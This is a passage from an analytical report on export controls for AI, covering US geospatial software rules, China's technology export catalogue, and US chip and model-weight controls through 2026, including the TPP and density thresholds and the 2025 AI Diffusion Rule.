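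The government proposed its geospatial control to the Wassenaar Arrangement during the first year. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2021 it had too little time to discuss the proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) gives these reasons for extending the control to 6 January 2023. BIS did not move the software to a permanent entry before then, and the control expired, but the wording has stayed in the regulations. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, checked in June 2026, shows all four features with the 2023 date beside them. An exporter who reads the description but misses the date could conclude that the control still applies.

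Lawyers and officials have disagreed about whether this was a section 1758 control. Akin Gump argued in 2020 that it was not, and suspected that BIS had chosen the 0Y521 procedure because section 1758 required public comment before a rule took effect. Rafaelof noted that BIS had not linked the control to the emerging-technology list. By 2022, BIS was calling it "consistent with" section 1758, and the presentation by Gonzalez and Koren appears to count it as the only unilateral control under that section. The classification made little practical difference, because both procedures give the United States about three years to persuade other countries to join before officials must reconsider acting alone.

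### China's catalogue

China's government maintains a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies. To export a restricted one, a company must obtain a letter of intent from the commerce authorities before substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer, then apply for a licence after signing the contract. The rules also cover transfers through investment and technical cooperation, so a company may need permission to sell a business if the buyer will receive restricted technology with it.

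The catalogue dates from 2001, but China has used it more actively as part of a wider policy change. Sutter, a specialist in Asian trade, describes laws and measures since early 2020 that strengthen the Chinese government's control over commerce inside and outside the country. Some resemble US rules in form, though China applies them differently.

On 28 August 2020, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued the first major revision of the technology catalogue since 2008. The revision added personalised information services that use data analysis to choose what to send each user, and technology for automatically grading spoken language, to the list of restricted technologies. It also added "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology", with speech recognition, voice activation and interactive understanding as examples. These entries did not specify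 an accuracy level, a type of neural network or a minimum number of users. Read literally, the entry on personalised services could apply to a music app or an online shop as well as to a large social network.

The timing suggests that officials had TikTok in mind. Earlier that month President Trump had ordered its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app's US operations. TikTok's recommendation system, which chooses videos by predicting what each user will watch, was one of the most valuable things a buyer could acquire. The day after the revision, the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, as saying ByteDance should consider whether it needed to suspend the sale negotiations. ByteDance said it would follow the new rules. Although the entry did not name TikTok, it gave the Chinese government a say in any sale that included the recommendation system.

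That power still mattered in later negotiations. In March 2023 the Ministry of Commerce said that a sale of TikTok would involve exporting technology and would need approval. In September 2025 Chinese and US officials reached a framework agreement, which a Chinese official said included a licence to use the algorithm. The new US joint venture, in which ByteDance kept just under 20%, took over in January 2026 and planned to retrain the recommendation system on US users' data. Retraining changes what the system has learned from its users but does not necessarily require a new design, so the parties still needed an arrangement for using ByteDance's technology.

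Chinese officials cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 in December 2023, and added technology for making battery cathodes in July 2025. They kept the restriction on personalised recommendation.

Meta's purchase of Manus raised a harder question of definition. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as researching a subject or building a website. Its developers started the company in China and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta announced the purchase in December 2025. In January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with the laws on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment.

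The catalogue has no separate entry for AI agents. Manus follows instructions in ordinary language, so officials could argue that it includes "interactive understanding" technology, but the same argument would apply to almost every chatbot. The company's move to Singapore also makes it hard to say when an export took place. If engineers developed restricted technology in China and transferred it to Singapore, the export may have happened before Meta made its offer.

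### The Wassenaar and EU lists

Most countries that control dual-use technology take much of their list from international agreements. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common entries and then put them into their own laws. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) records the changes the United States made after the December 2019 meeting. Because decisions require consensus, one member can block an addition. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) notes that Russia belongs to Wassenaar and to two of the other three main export control groups. The paper also expects a future system to include foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

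The Wassenaar list has no general entry for such models, but it has long included "neural computers". It defines them as devices whose hardware can change the weights and number of connections among many computing elements based on earlier data. In most modern AI systems, software changes the weights while the chip's wiring stays the same. Despite its name, the entry therefore misses nearly all the computers that run neural networks.

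The European Union's dual-use list, an annex to a 2021 regulation, closely follows the international lists and, like them, has no general entry for AI models. The regulation separately allows member states to require permission to export unlisted cyber-surveillance products that a buyer may use for repression or serious human rights violations. It defines these as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunications systems. A program that uses AI for this purpose can qualify, whatever kind of model it contains.

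Governments can also impose controls without waiting for every Wassenaar member to agree. ST&R's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes a US rule that imposed worldwide controls on quantum computers, chipmaking tools and other items. The rule included a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls, so that allies could coordinate outside the Wassenaar process.

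### When one model performs thousands of tasks

The geospatial rule was based on the assumption that a sensitive task had its own program. General-purpose models weakened this assumption while the rule was still in force. In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and others soon adapted it to analyse satellite images with open-source software. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) uses this example to argue that highly specific export controls fail to cover foundation models.

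Some versions of CLIP differed from the controlled software on all four of the rule's features. CLIP had no graphical interface for marking objects, and its developers had not built it specially for geospatial images. A user could describe an object in words instead of training a detector on positive and negative samples, and some versions did not use a convolutional neural network. An analyst could still use the model for much the same purpose as the controlled software. Adding more technical features to the definition would have made it narrower still, since each one gives developers another way to fall outside it.

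Officials could have covered CLIP by deleting the four features and controlling any software "capable of" finding objects in geospatial images. But that would also have covered ordinary image-recognition systems, including many that their makers had never tested on satellite images. The universities had warned against this wording in 2019. The wording is even harder to apply to a current general-purpose model, which may be able to write code and translate speech as well as identify buildings. Its developer cannot list every task that users will discover.

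*Mind the Gap* (2024) objects more broadly that AI systems have no unique hardware or software components that a government could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing, and that what distinguishes an AI system is what it has learned from data. This argument is strongest against controls on common programming tools or network designs. It is weaker against a control on the weights of one finished model, because a developer can identify the file and limit who receives it. Even then, no one can tell from the weights which of the model's many abilities a customer will use.

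Functional definitions work better for products with a limited purpose. A US export control from December 2024 covers machines that assemble peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, some of them toxins. It applies to machines that are at least partly automated and can produce a batch of one millimole (a measure of the number of molecules) or more. Gonzalez and Koren explain that officials considered clear technical parameters important for enforcing the control. A manufacturer can check the batch size before selling a machine, and a buyer cannot raise a much smaller machine's capacity to the threshold by typing a new instruction.

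For AI models, a comparable rule would have to specify how well a model must perform a task and under what test conditions. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use category 0Y521 for this once it has identified the technical parameters that make a model a concern. Developers would then have a common description to follow, but they would need to test each new model against it, including with tools and prompts that were not available when BIS wrote the rule. The category is also temporary, so the government would have three years to find a permanent entry for the control, justify an extension or let it expire.

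## AI chips since 2022: a performance limit redrawn after new products

Chips are easier to describe than models because their manufacturers publish performance figures. In October 2022, BIS set a performance limit for AI chips in ECCN 3A090.

In the 1990s officials raised the supercomputer limit when ordinary computers reached it, but they at first tightened 3A090. When Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the world's AI chips, made products that fell just outside the entry, BIS redrew it to cover them. Since the summer of 2025 the government has approved some sales to China again, mostly by changing how it treats licence applications.

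### The October 2022 test

The restrictions began in August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. The letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Six weeks later, BIS put a similar test into a public rule.

As the Bureau of Industry and Security first wrote it, 3A090 covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

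- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out memory chips.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips usually process short numbers faster than long ones, so the formula multiplies speed by bit length to compensate. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The 2006 supercomputer formula ignored numbers shorter than 64 bits, but developers train AI models mainly with short numbers because small rounding errors do little harm.

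BIS included the data exchange condition because a large model does not fit on one chip. Developers divide the training among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. If the links are slow, the processors sit idle part of the time.

The new entry added a class of chips to the control list, and BIS said it would presumptively deny most applications to send them to China. It gave military and human rights reasons, saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. BIS considered the matter too urgent for section 1758 and its public comment period. In January 2023 it applied the same controls to Macau (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

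### The A800 and H800

Entry 3A090 covered only chips that met both of its conditions. In November 2022 Nvidia began offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in March 2023, with the H100's computing speed for AI work but links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The H800 scored more than 15,800 on the measure where the limit was 4,800, but Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence because of its slower links.

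Good engineers could largely overcome the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and wrote software that let the chips compute while they were exchanging data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already explained, when it revised the entry in October 2023, that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips that were covered.

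### Total processing performance and performance density

The 2023 revision dropped link speed from the test, as the National Law Review noted at the time. The revision kept the figure of 4,800 but clarified the formula, and it added a second measure based on chip size.

Total processing performance (TPP) is defined as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations the chip can perform per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately, as on data sheets. If a chip has several modes, the exporter uses the one with the highest TPP. Speed gained by skipping zeros in the data does not count, although manufacturers often advertise it. BIS adopted this definition after companies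 complained that the 2022 rule did not define "operation".

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes only processing silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS added the measure to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a company divided an H100 into four equal parts, each part would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but its density would be the same as the original's because it would also have a quarter of the silicon.

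The revised entry has two paragraphs. Paragraph 3A090.a covers chips with

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

Paragraph 3A090.b covers less powerful chips with

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Exporters need a licence for data-centre chips covered by the entry's first paragraph. BIS created a licence exception for those covered by the second. Under this exception, the exporter notifies BIS before shipping to China, and BIS and other agencies have 25 days to object. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are outside the entry if their TPP is below 4,800, and qualify for the same exception if it is higher.

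The A100, for example, performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate computations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above the limit of 4,800. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04, also slightly above the limit of 5.92.

The table applies both versions of the rule to eight Nvidia chips, including some released after the 2022 version was replaced. The specifications are Nvidia's, and the link speeds are for each chip's main connection.

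| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| L4 | 1,940 | 294 | 6.6 | 64 | Not covered | Covered |
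| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 64 | Not covered | Covered, exception available |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | 4,708 | 609 | 7.7 | 64 | Not covered | Not covered |

The L4 is a small data-centre chip with less than half the TPP of an A100, and only the density measure catches it.

Gaming cards raise the same problem as in 1999, when a PlayStation was about to count as a supercomputer. BIS wrote the exclusion for chips outside data centres so that the entry would not cover more and more consumer products over time. But the exclusion applies only below a fixed TPP of 4,800, and the RTX 4090 was already above it. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower card for China with a TPP about 2% below the limit. If Nvidia marketed the same chip for data centres, its density would put it in 3A090.a. The RTX 5090 of January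 2025, the next generation's top gaming card, has a TPP of about 6,700. The card below it, the RTX 5080, is at about 3,600, so a successor one third faster would reach the limit.

In 2023 the controls expanded to cover more destinations as well as more chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to dozens of other countries, including several in the Gulf and Central Asia, and to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated. It would presume approval of licences for most of the added countries. BIS said it had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres abroad.

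The older limit on whole computers was still rising during this period. The Wassenaar limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 and had reached 29 by the time of the 2022 rule. The 2023 rule listed it as 70. A company asked BIS whether this limit or the chip limit in 3A090 applied to its products. BIS answered that a product could exceed both, because the older limit covers the combined performance of the chips in a computer, while 3A090 covers each chip separately.

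### The H20

Within weeks of the 2023 rule, reports appeared of three new Nvidia chips for China, each just under one of the new limits. The L2 had a TPP of about 1,540, against a limit of 1,600. The L20 had a TPP of about 1,910 and a density of 3.1, against a density limit of 3.2. The H20, the most important of the three, had a TPP of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400.

Nvidia kept the H20's TPP at 2,368 because of the density limits. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more falls outside the entry only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 2,400 ÷ 1.6 = 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Chipmaking machines cannot print a single die much larger than about 860 square millimetres. Below a TPP of 2,400, the density must be under 3.2, so the H20 needed more than 2,368 ÷ 3.2 = 740 square millimetres. The H100's die has 814, so Nvidia could use a die of that size, at nearly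 full manufacturing cost, and sell it with about 15% of the H100's computing speed.

The second version of the rule limited computing speed much more effectively than the first. Nvidia's A800, designed to comply with the first version, had a third less link speed than the A100 but the same computing speed. The H20, designed for the second version, had only a small fraction of the H100's computing speed. But neither of the rule's measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, covers memory. The H20 could read about 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, compared with about 3,350 for the standard H100.

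Memory speed matters most after training, when the model is used to generate answers. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new piece of text, and it often spends more time reading than calculating. The H20 was faster than the H100 for some of this work. That advantage became more important from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. Training such models also involves generating a lot of text.

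### Controls on memory and on chip factories

In December 2024 BIS added a third paragraph, 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and nearly all advanced AI chips use it. The paragraph covers stacks with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack, which moves about 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 120 square millimetres, has a density close to 7. BIS acknowledged that every stack then in production was above the limit.

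BIS also added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls, saying it was essential for training and running AI models at scale. The change mainly affected Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which bought HBM from abroad for their own processors. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, made nearly all of it. The new control did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which contains HBM.

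In January 2025, after the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC discovered that processors it had made for another customer were in a Huawei AI chip, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on chip factories. They must presume that any processor made with advanced methods belongs in 3A090.a, unless a trusted designer vouches for it or a trusted packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. These scheduled increases are a small version of the automatic increase that national security agencies rejected for supercomputers in 1999. In February, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the wording of 3A090 after these changes.

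Another rule from the same week would have required licences to export the most powerful chips to almost any country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### The H20 letter and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Officials said they were concerned the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD, Nvidia's main US competitor, faced a similar requirement for its MI308 chip.

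The set of controlled chips had grown, but the text of 3A090 did not show it. The letter again used link speed, which BIS had removed from the entry 18 months earlier, and added memory bandwidth, which the limits for processors had never included. The public learned of the change because Nvidia must disclose large losses to its shareholders, and it wrote off about $4.5 billion in H20 inventory and orders.

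The government reversed course in July, when Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip and that it was better for Chinese developers to depend on American technology than to switch to their own. He also linked the decision to a trade agreement on rare-earth magnets. BIS still required licences for the same chips but was now willing to approve sales.

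In August the administration added the condition that Nvidia and AMD pay the government 15% of the proceeds. The legal basis for this was doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for processing licence applications. Later that month Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the government had not published any regulation setting out the payment (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political problems were resolved.

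Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's results, large orders never came, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s that quarter.

### The H200 and the January 2026 ceilings

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. AMD could sell its MI325X. JD Supra reports that the government would receive 25% this time. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes the president's stated reasons, which included supporting American manufacturing and benefiting taxpayers.

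The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision in January. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) left 3A090 unchanged, so the H200 still needs a licence. But BIS now reviews an application case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total DRAM bandwidth is the speed at which the processor exchanges data with its memory, whether or not the memory is in the same package.

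The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, and therefore the same TPP of 15,832. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% below the ceiling of 21,000, and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both ceilings, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000. Like the limits of 2022, the two ceilings were evidently set with particular products in mind, but this time the government wanted to allow their export.

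An applicant also has to meet a long list of conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- The total TPP of the units sent to China and Macau must not exceed half of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must not be a military user, and must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.
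- An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, on US soil, to confirm the chip's performance.

The second condition works against chips like the H20. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its limit, which is half of those sales, is zero. For three years Nvidia had designed weaker chips for the Chinese market. Under this policy it is easier to sell China a standard product like the H200, even though the H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20.

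The policy applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for shipments of the same chips to China from other countries. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States first. This route allows for the laboratory test and lets the government collect its 25% as an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional problem of taxing exports.

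BIS justified the change as a way to preserve US leadership in AI, and expected it to add about 100 licence applications a year. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in a statement published by the agency that export controls should evolve with technology and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry. This is nearly the opposite of BIS's reasoning in 2022, when it treated the less powerful A100 as a danger because of what China's military could do with it. The H200 had not become less useful to a military, but Nvidia had since developed faster chips, so selling it reduced the US lead by less than it would have before.

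### Chip sales to China in 2026

The new policy led to few sales at first. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve applications faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But in July he told a congressional committee that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement covered both mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

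By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. It required its own import licences and decided on them case by case. The first deliveries under this system went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company had US permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Nvidia was so unsure of the market that its $108 billion revenue forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China.

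Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia in the end sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in China that quarter. On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping them, although the US government had not withdrawn its permission. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China had already been refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the outlet that the Chinese government would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better hardware from Nvidia.

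China's refusals complicate the foreign availability argument of the 1990s. Domestic chips were weaker than the H200, but the government still preferred them because each imported chip took a sale from a Chinese manufacturer. This weakens Lutnick's case for selling, since a country that refuses the chips does not become dependent on them. Chinese developers may still have had a use for US chips. Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which remain too powerful to qualify under the January policy. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, suggested that this training may have taken place in data centres outside China. The day before Nvidia's announcement, BIS issued a rule restricting such remote use and extending chip limits to five more countries.

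## The 2025 rule on model weights and its limit of 10^26 operations

Chip controls limit the models that a foreign buyer can train, but they do not cover models that already exist. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It added ECCN 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes this as the first export control on model weights. The rule also extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world.

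### Why BIS chose weights, compute and 10^26

BIS controlled the weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish a model's design, and rivals can reverse-engineer much of the supporting code, but training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Someone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the developer's safeguards. BIS worried that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, since anyone with the file can copy and share it.

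The abilities that concerned BIS included helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon and carrying out cyberattacks. It based the entry on training compute, which it called "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, rather than on a test for these abilities. Research had shown that, for a given design, models trained with more compute tend to perform better. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they could tell in advance whether a model would be covered. There is still disagreement about how good a proxy compute is. BIS said it would consider better measures if they became available.

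BIS gave two reasons for choosing 10^26. First, companies already stored models below that level around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable ones, so controlling such models would achieve little. The point about foreign models repeats the foreign availability argument of the 1990s. Second, government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. This was a forecast, and BIS gave no test results to show that the danger rises sharply at 10^26.

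The figure of 10^26 operations had already appeared in Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order did not restrict exports, but it required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set the limit at 10^23.

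BIS used the higher figure as an export limit but set no equivalent of the lower one, even though it gave a model trained on biological sequences as an example of the danger. A small, specialised biology model therefore fell outside 4E091. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, a week after the export rule took effect.

### Counting the operations

The count includes pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and all later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular job. It excludes collecting and selecting the data. Developers count the calculations that the training requires, whatever hardware they use, so time that chips spend idle makes no difference. The count also does not adjust for bit length, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, whereas the chip limit in 3A090 gives the 16-bit operation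 twice the weight.

BIS worked through the arithmetic for a network with a single layer. If I inputs each connect to O outputs, the layer has N = I × O weights. Running one piece of data forward through the layer takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2N operations. Working backward to find out how each weight should change takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes

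C = 6ND

operations. Researchers use the same formula as an approximation for large language models, with D as the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, a leading open-weight model of 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the limit. A model of the same size would reach 10^26 after about 41 trillion tokens.

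A developer could keep this count low through distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. BIS therefore added a provision that applies if more than 10% of the training operations use unpublished data generated by a single model. The developer must then add the operations that model performed to generate the data. If that model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations used to train it too.

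Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a small model, mostly on the unpublished answers of a private model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model's count is at least 2.2 × 10^26, or 11 times the number of operations the company used, so 4E091 covers it. The provision also treats different versions of a model as one model, so it appears to count much of the text that a reasoning model generates for its own training.

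The provision would have been hard to apply to a company that distilled another developer's model. Leading developers seldom publish how much compute they use, so the company would have had to guess that figure, the largest number in its calculation.

### Exclusions that depend on open models

4E091 does not cover weights that a developer has published, however much compute went into them. A company could therefore need a licence to send weights to one customer in Warsaw but not to post the same weights online. The exclusion follows from the general exemption for published technology, but BIS also defended it as policy. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. Small research groups used open models to study safety, and small companies built translation tools with them. BIS concluded that these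 benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

Another exclusion covers some closed models. BIS explained it as freeing any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. The binding text works differently, because it compares amounts of compute:

1. Find the most capable published model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks, or standard tests.
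2. Estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Call this number B.
3. Exempt any closed model trained with fewer than B operations.

A closed model therefore needs a licence only if its training took at least 10^26 operations or B, whichever is larger. When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exclusion made no difference at first. But B rises whenever someone publishes a more capable model. BIS also specified that B should not fall when researchers find ways to train with fewer operations, so the effective limit could only rise.

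Suppose two models, Alder and Birch, are closed, and the developer of a third, Cedar, plans to publish its weights. Before Cedar comes out, a company using the best published methods would need 5 × 10^25 operations to match the best open-weight model. That is below the rule's limit of 10^26, so the effective limit for Alder and Birch is 10^26. Matching Cedar would take 3 × 10^26 operations, so the effective limit rises to 3 × 10^26 once Cedar's weights are published.

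| Model | Training operations | Before Cedar's release | After Cedar's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 × 10^26 | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Birch | 6 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |
| Cedar | 3 × 10^26 | Controlled while its weights are private | Not controlled |

Cedar's release removes the controls on Alder, although nobody has changed Alder or amended the regulations. If researchers later halve the computation needed to match Cedar, the limit stays at 3 × 10^26 and Alder remains uncontrolled. If another open model raises B to 7 × 10^26, Birch becomes uncontrolled too. The number of controlled models could still grow, but only if developers kept training closed models above the rising limit.

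Because the rule compares models by compute rather than ability, it can produce results that BIS did not intend. Alder would still be exempt if its developer used secret methods that made it far more capable than Cedar, and Birch would still need a licence even if its developer wasted much of its compute and produced a model worse than Cedar. The Alder case was quite likely to arise, since BIS observed that closed developers' private techniques let them build more capable models with the same compute.

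BIS had accepted the kind of automatic increase that security agencies rejected for supercomputers, and any developer in the world could trigger it. For example, a Chinese company would have loosened a US export control by publishing a strong enough model. This is consistent with the foreign availability argument.

B still had to be measured, but the entry named no benchmarks for doing so. An exporter could rely on guidance from BIS, or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if they had published one. Without either, it had to ask BIS for a ruling.

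The entry also exempts some models that companies make by training an open model further. A company might do this with private data and keep the new weights to itself, so the exemption for published weights would not apply. BIS allowed additional training of up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of B, whichever is higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry binds exporters.) Once Cedar is published, 25% of B is 7.5 × 10^25. A company that trains Cedar for another 5 × 10^25 operations needs no licence to export the result. If it uses 10^26, it needs a licence, because it exceeds the allowance and the total of 4 × 10^26 is above the effective limit.

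### The country tiers

The rule required a licence to send 4E091 weights or the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement for some countries. Commentators described the result as a three-tier system.

| Destination | Weights under 4E091 | Most powerful AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 partners | Licence exception, if the recipient meets security standards | Licence exception, after the buyer signs a certification |
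| Most other countries | Presumption of denial for companies based there | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The partners in the European Union were Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

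For weights, the location of a company's headquarters mattered more than the location of its computers. A US cloud company could store a controlled model in its own data centre in Poland, but a Polish company could not receive the same file without a licence, and BIS would presumptively deny it one. The recipient had to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data, vet its staff, and keep its main servers in rooms without windows. BIS delayed these security requirements until January 2026. It exempted permanent employees of companies based in the top tier from the deemed export rule, so those companies would not need a licence for each foreign engineer who worked with the weights.

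The rule capped chip exports to each middle-tier country at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. BIS could double the cap if the country's government gave security assurances. An individual buyer could also get about 1,700 H100s a year under a licence exception.

Companies that passed a detailed security review could install many more chips. Their allowance in each country rose every quarter, from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these amounts to stay roughly 12 months behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. Unlike these caps, which rose on a published schedule, the limit on weights depended on when somebody released a better open model.

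### Foreign-made weights and access through an interface

The rule also covered some models that nobody in the United States had helped to make. Under a new provision, a data centre abroad counted as a plant that produced weights. If its chips or servers were subject to the EAR and powerful enough to be on the control list, any 4E091 weights it produced were subject to the EAR too. A French company that trained a closed model in France on Nvidia chips could therefore have needed US permission to send it to a customer in Brazil. Training the model further on uncontrolled chips would not have removed the requirement. BIS argued that nobody could train such a model without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology.

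The same provision applied to a Chinese company that trained a closed model on US chips in Malaysia. The company would have needed a licence to send the weights to China. If it had published the weights, however, the exemption for open models would have applied, and the company could have used them anywhere.

BIS also warned cloud companies in the United States about renting chips to the US subsidiary of a firm based outside the top tier. If the subsidiary used the chips to train a 4E091 model, the cloud company had to ask whether the subsidiary planned to export the model.

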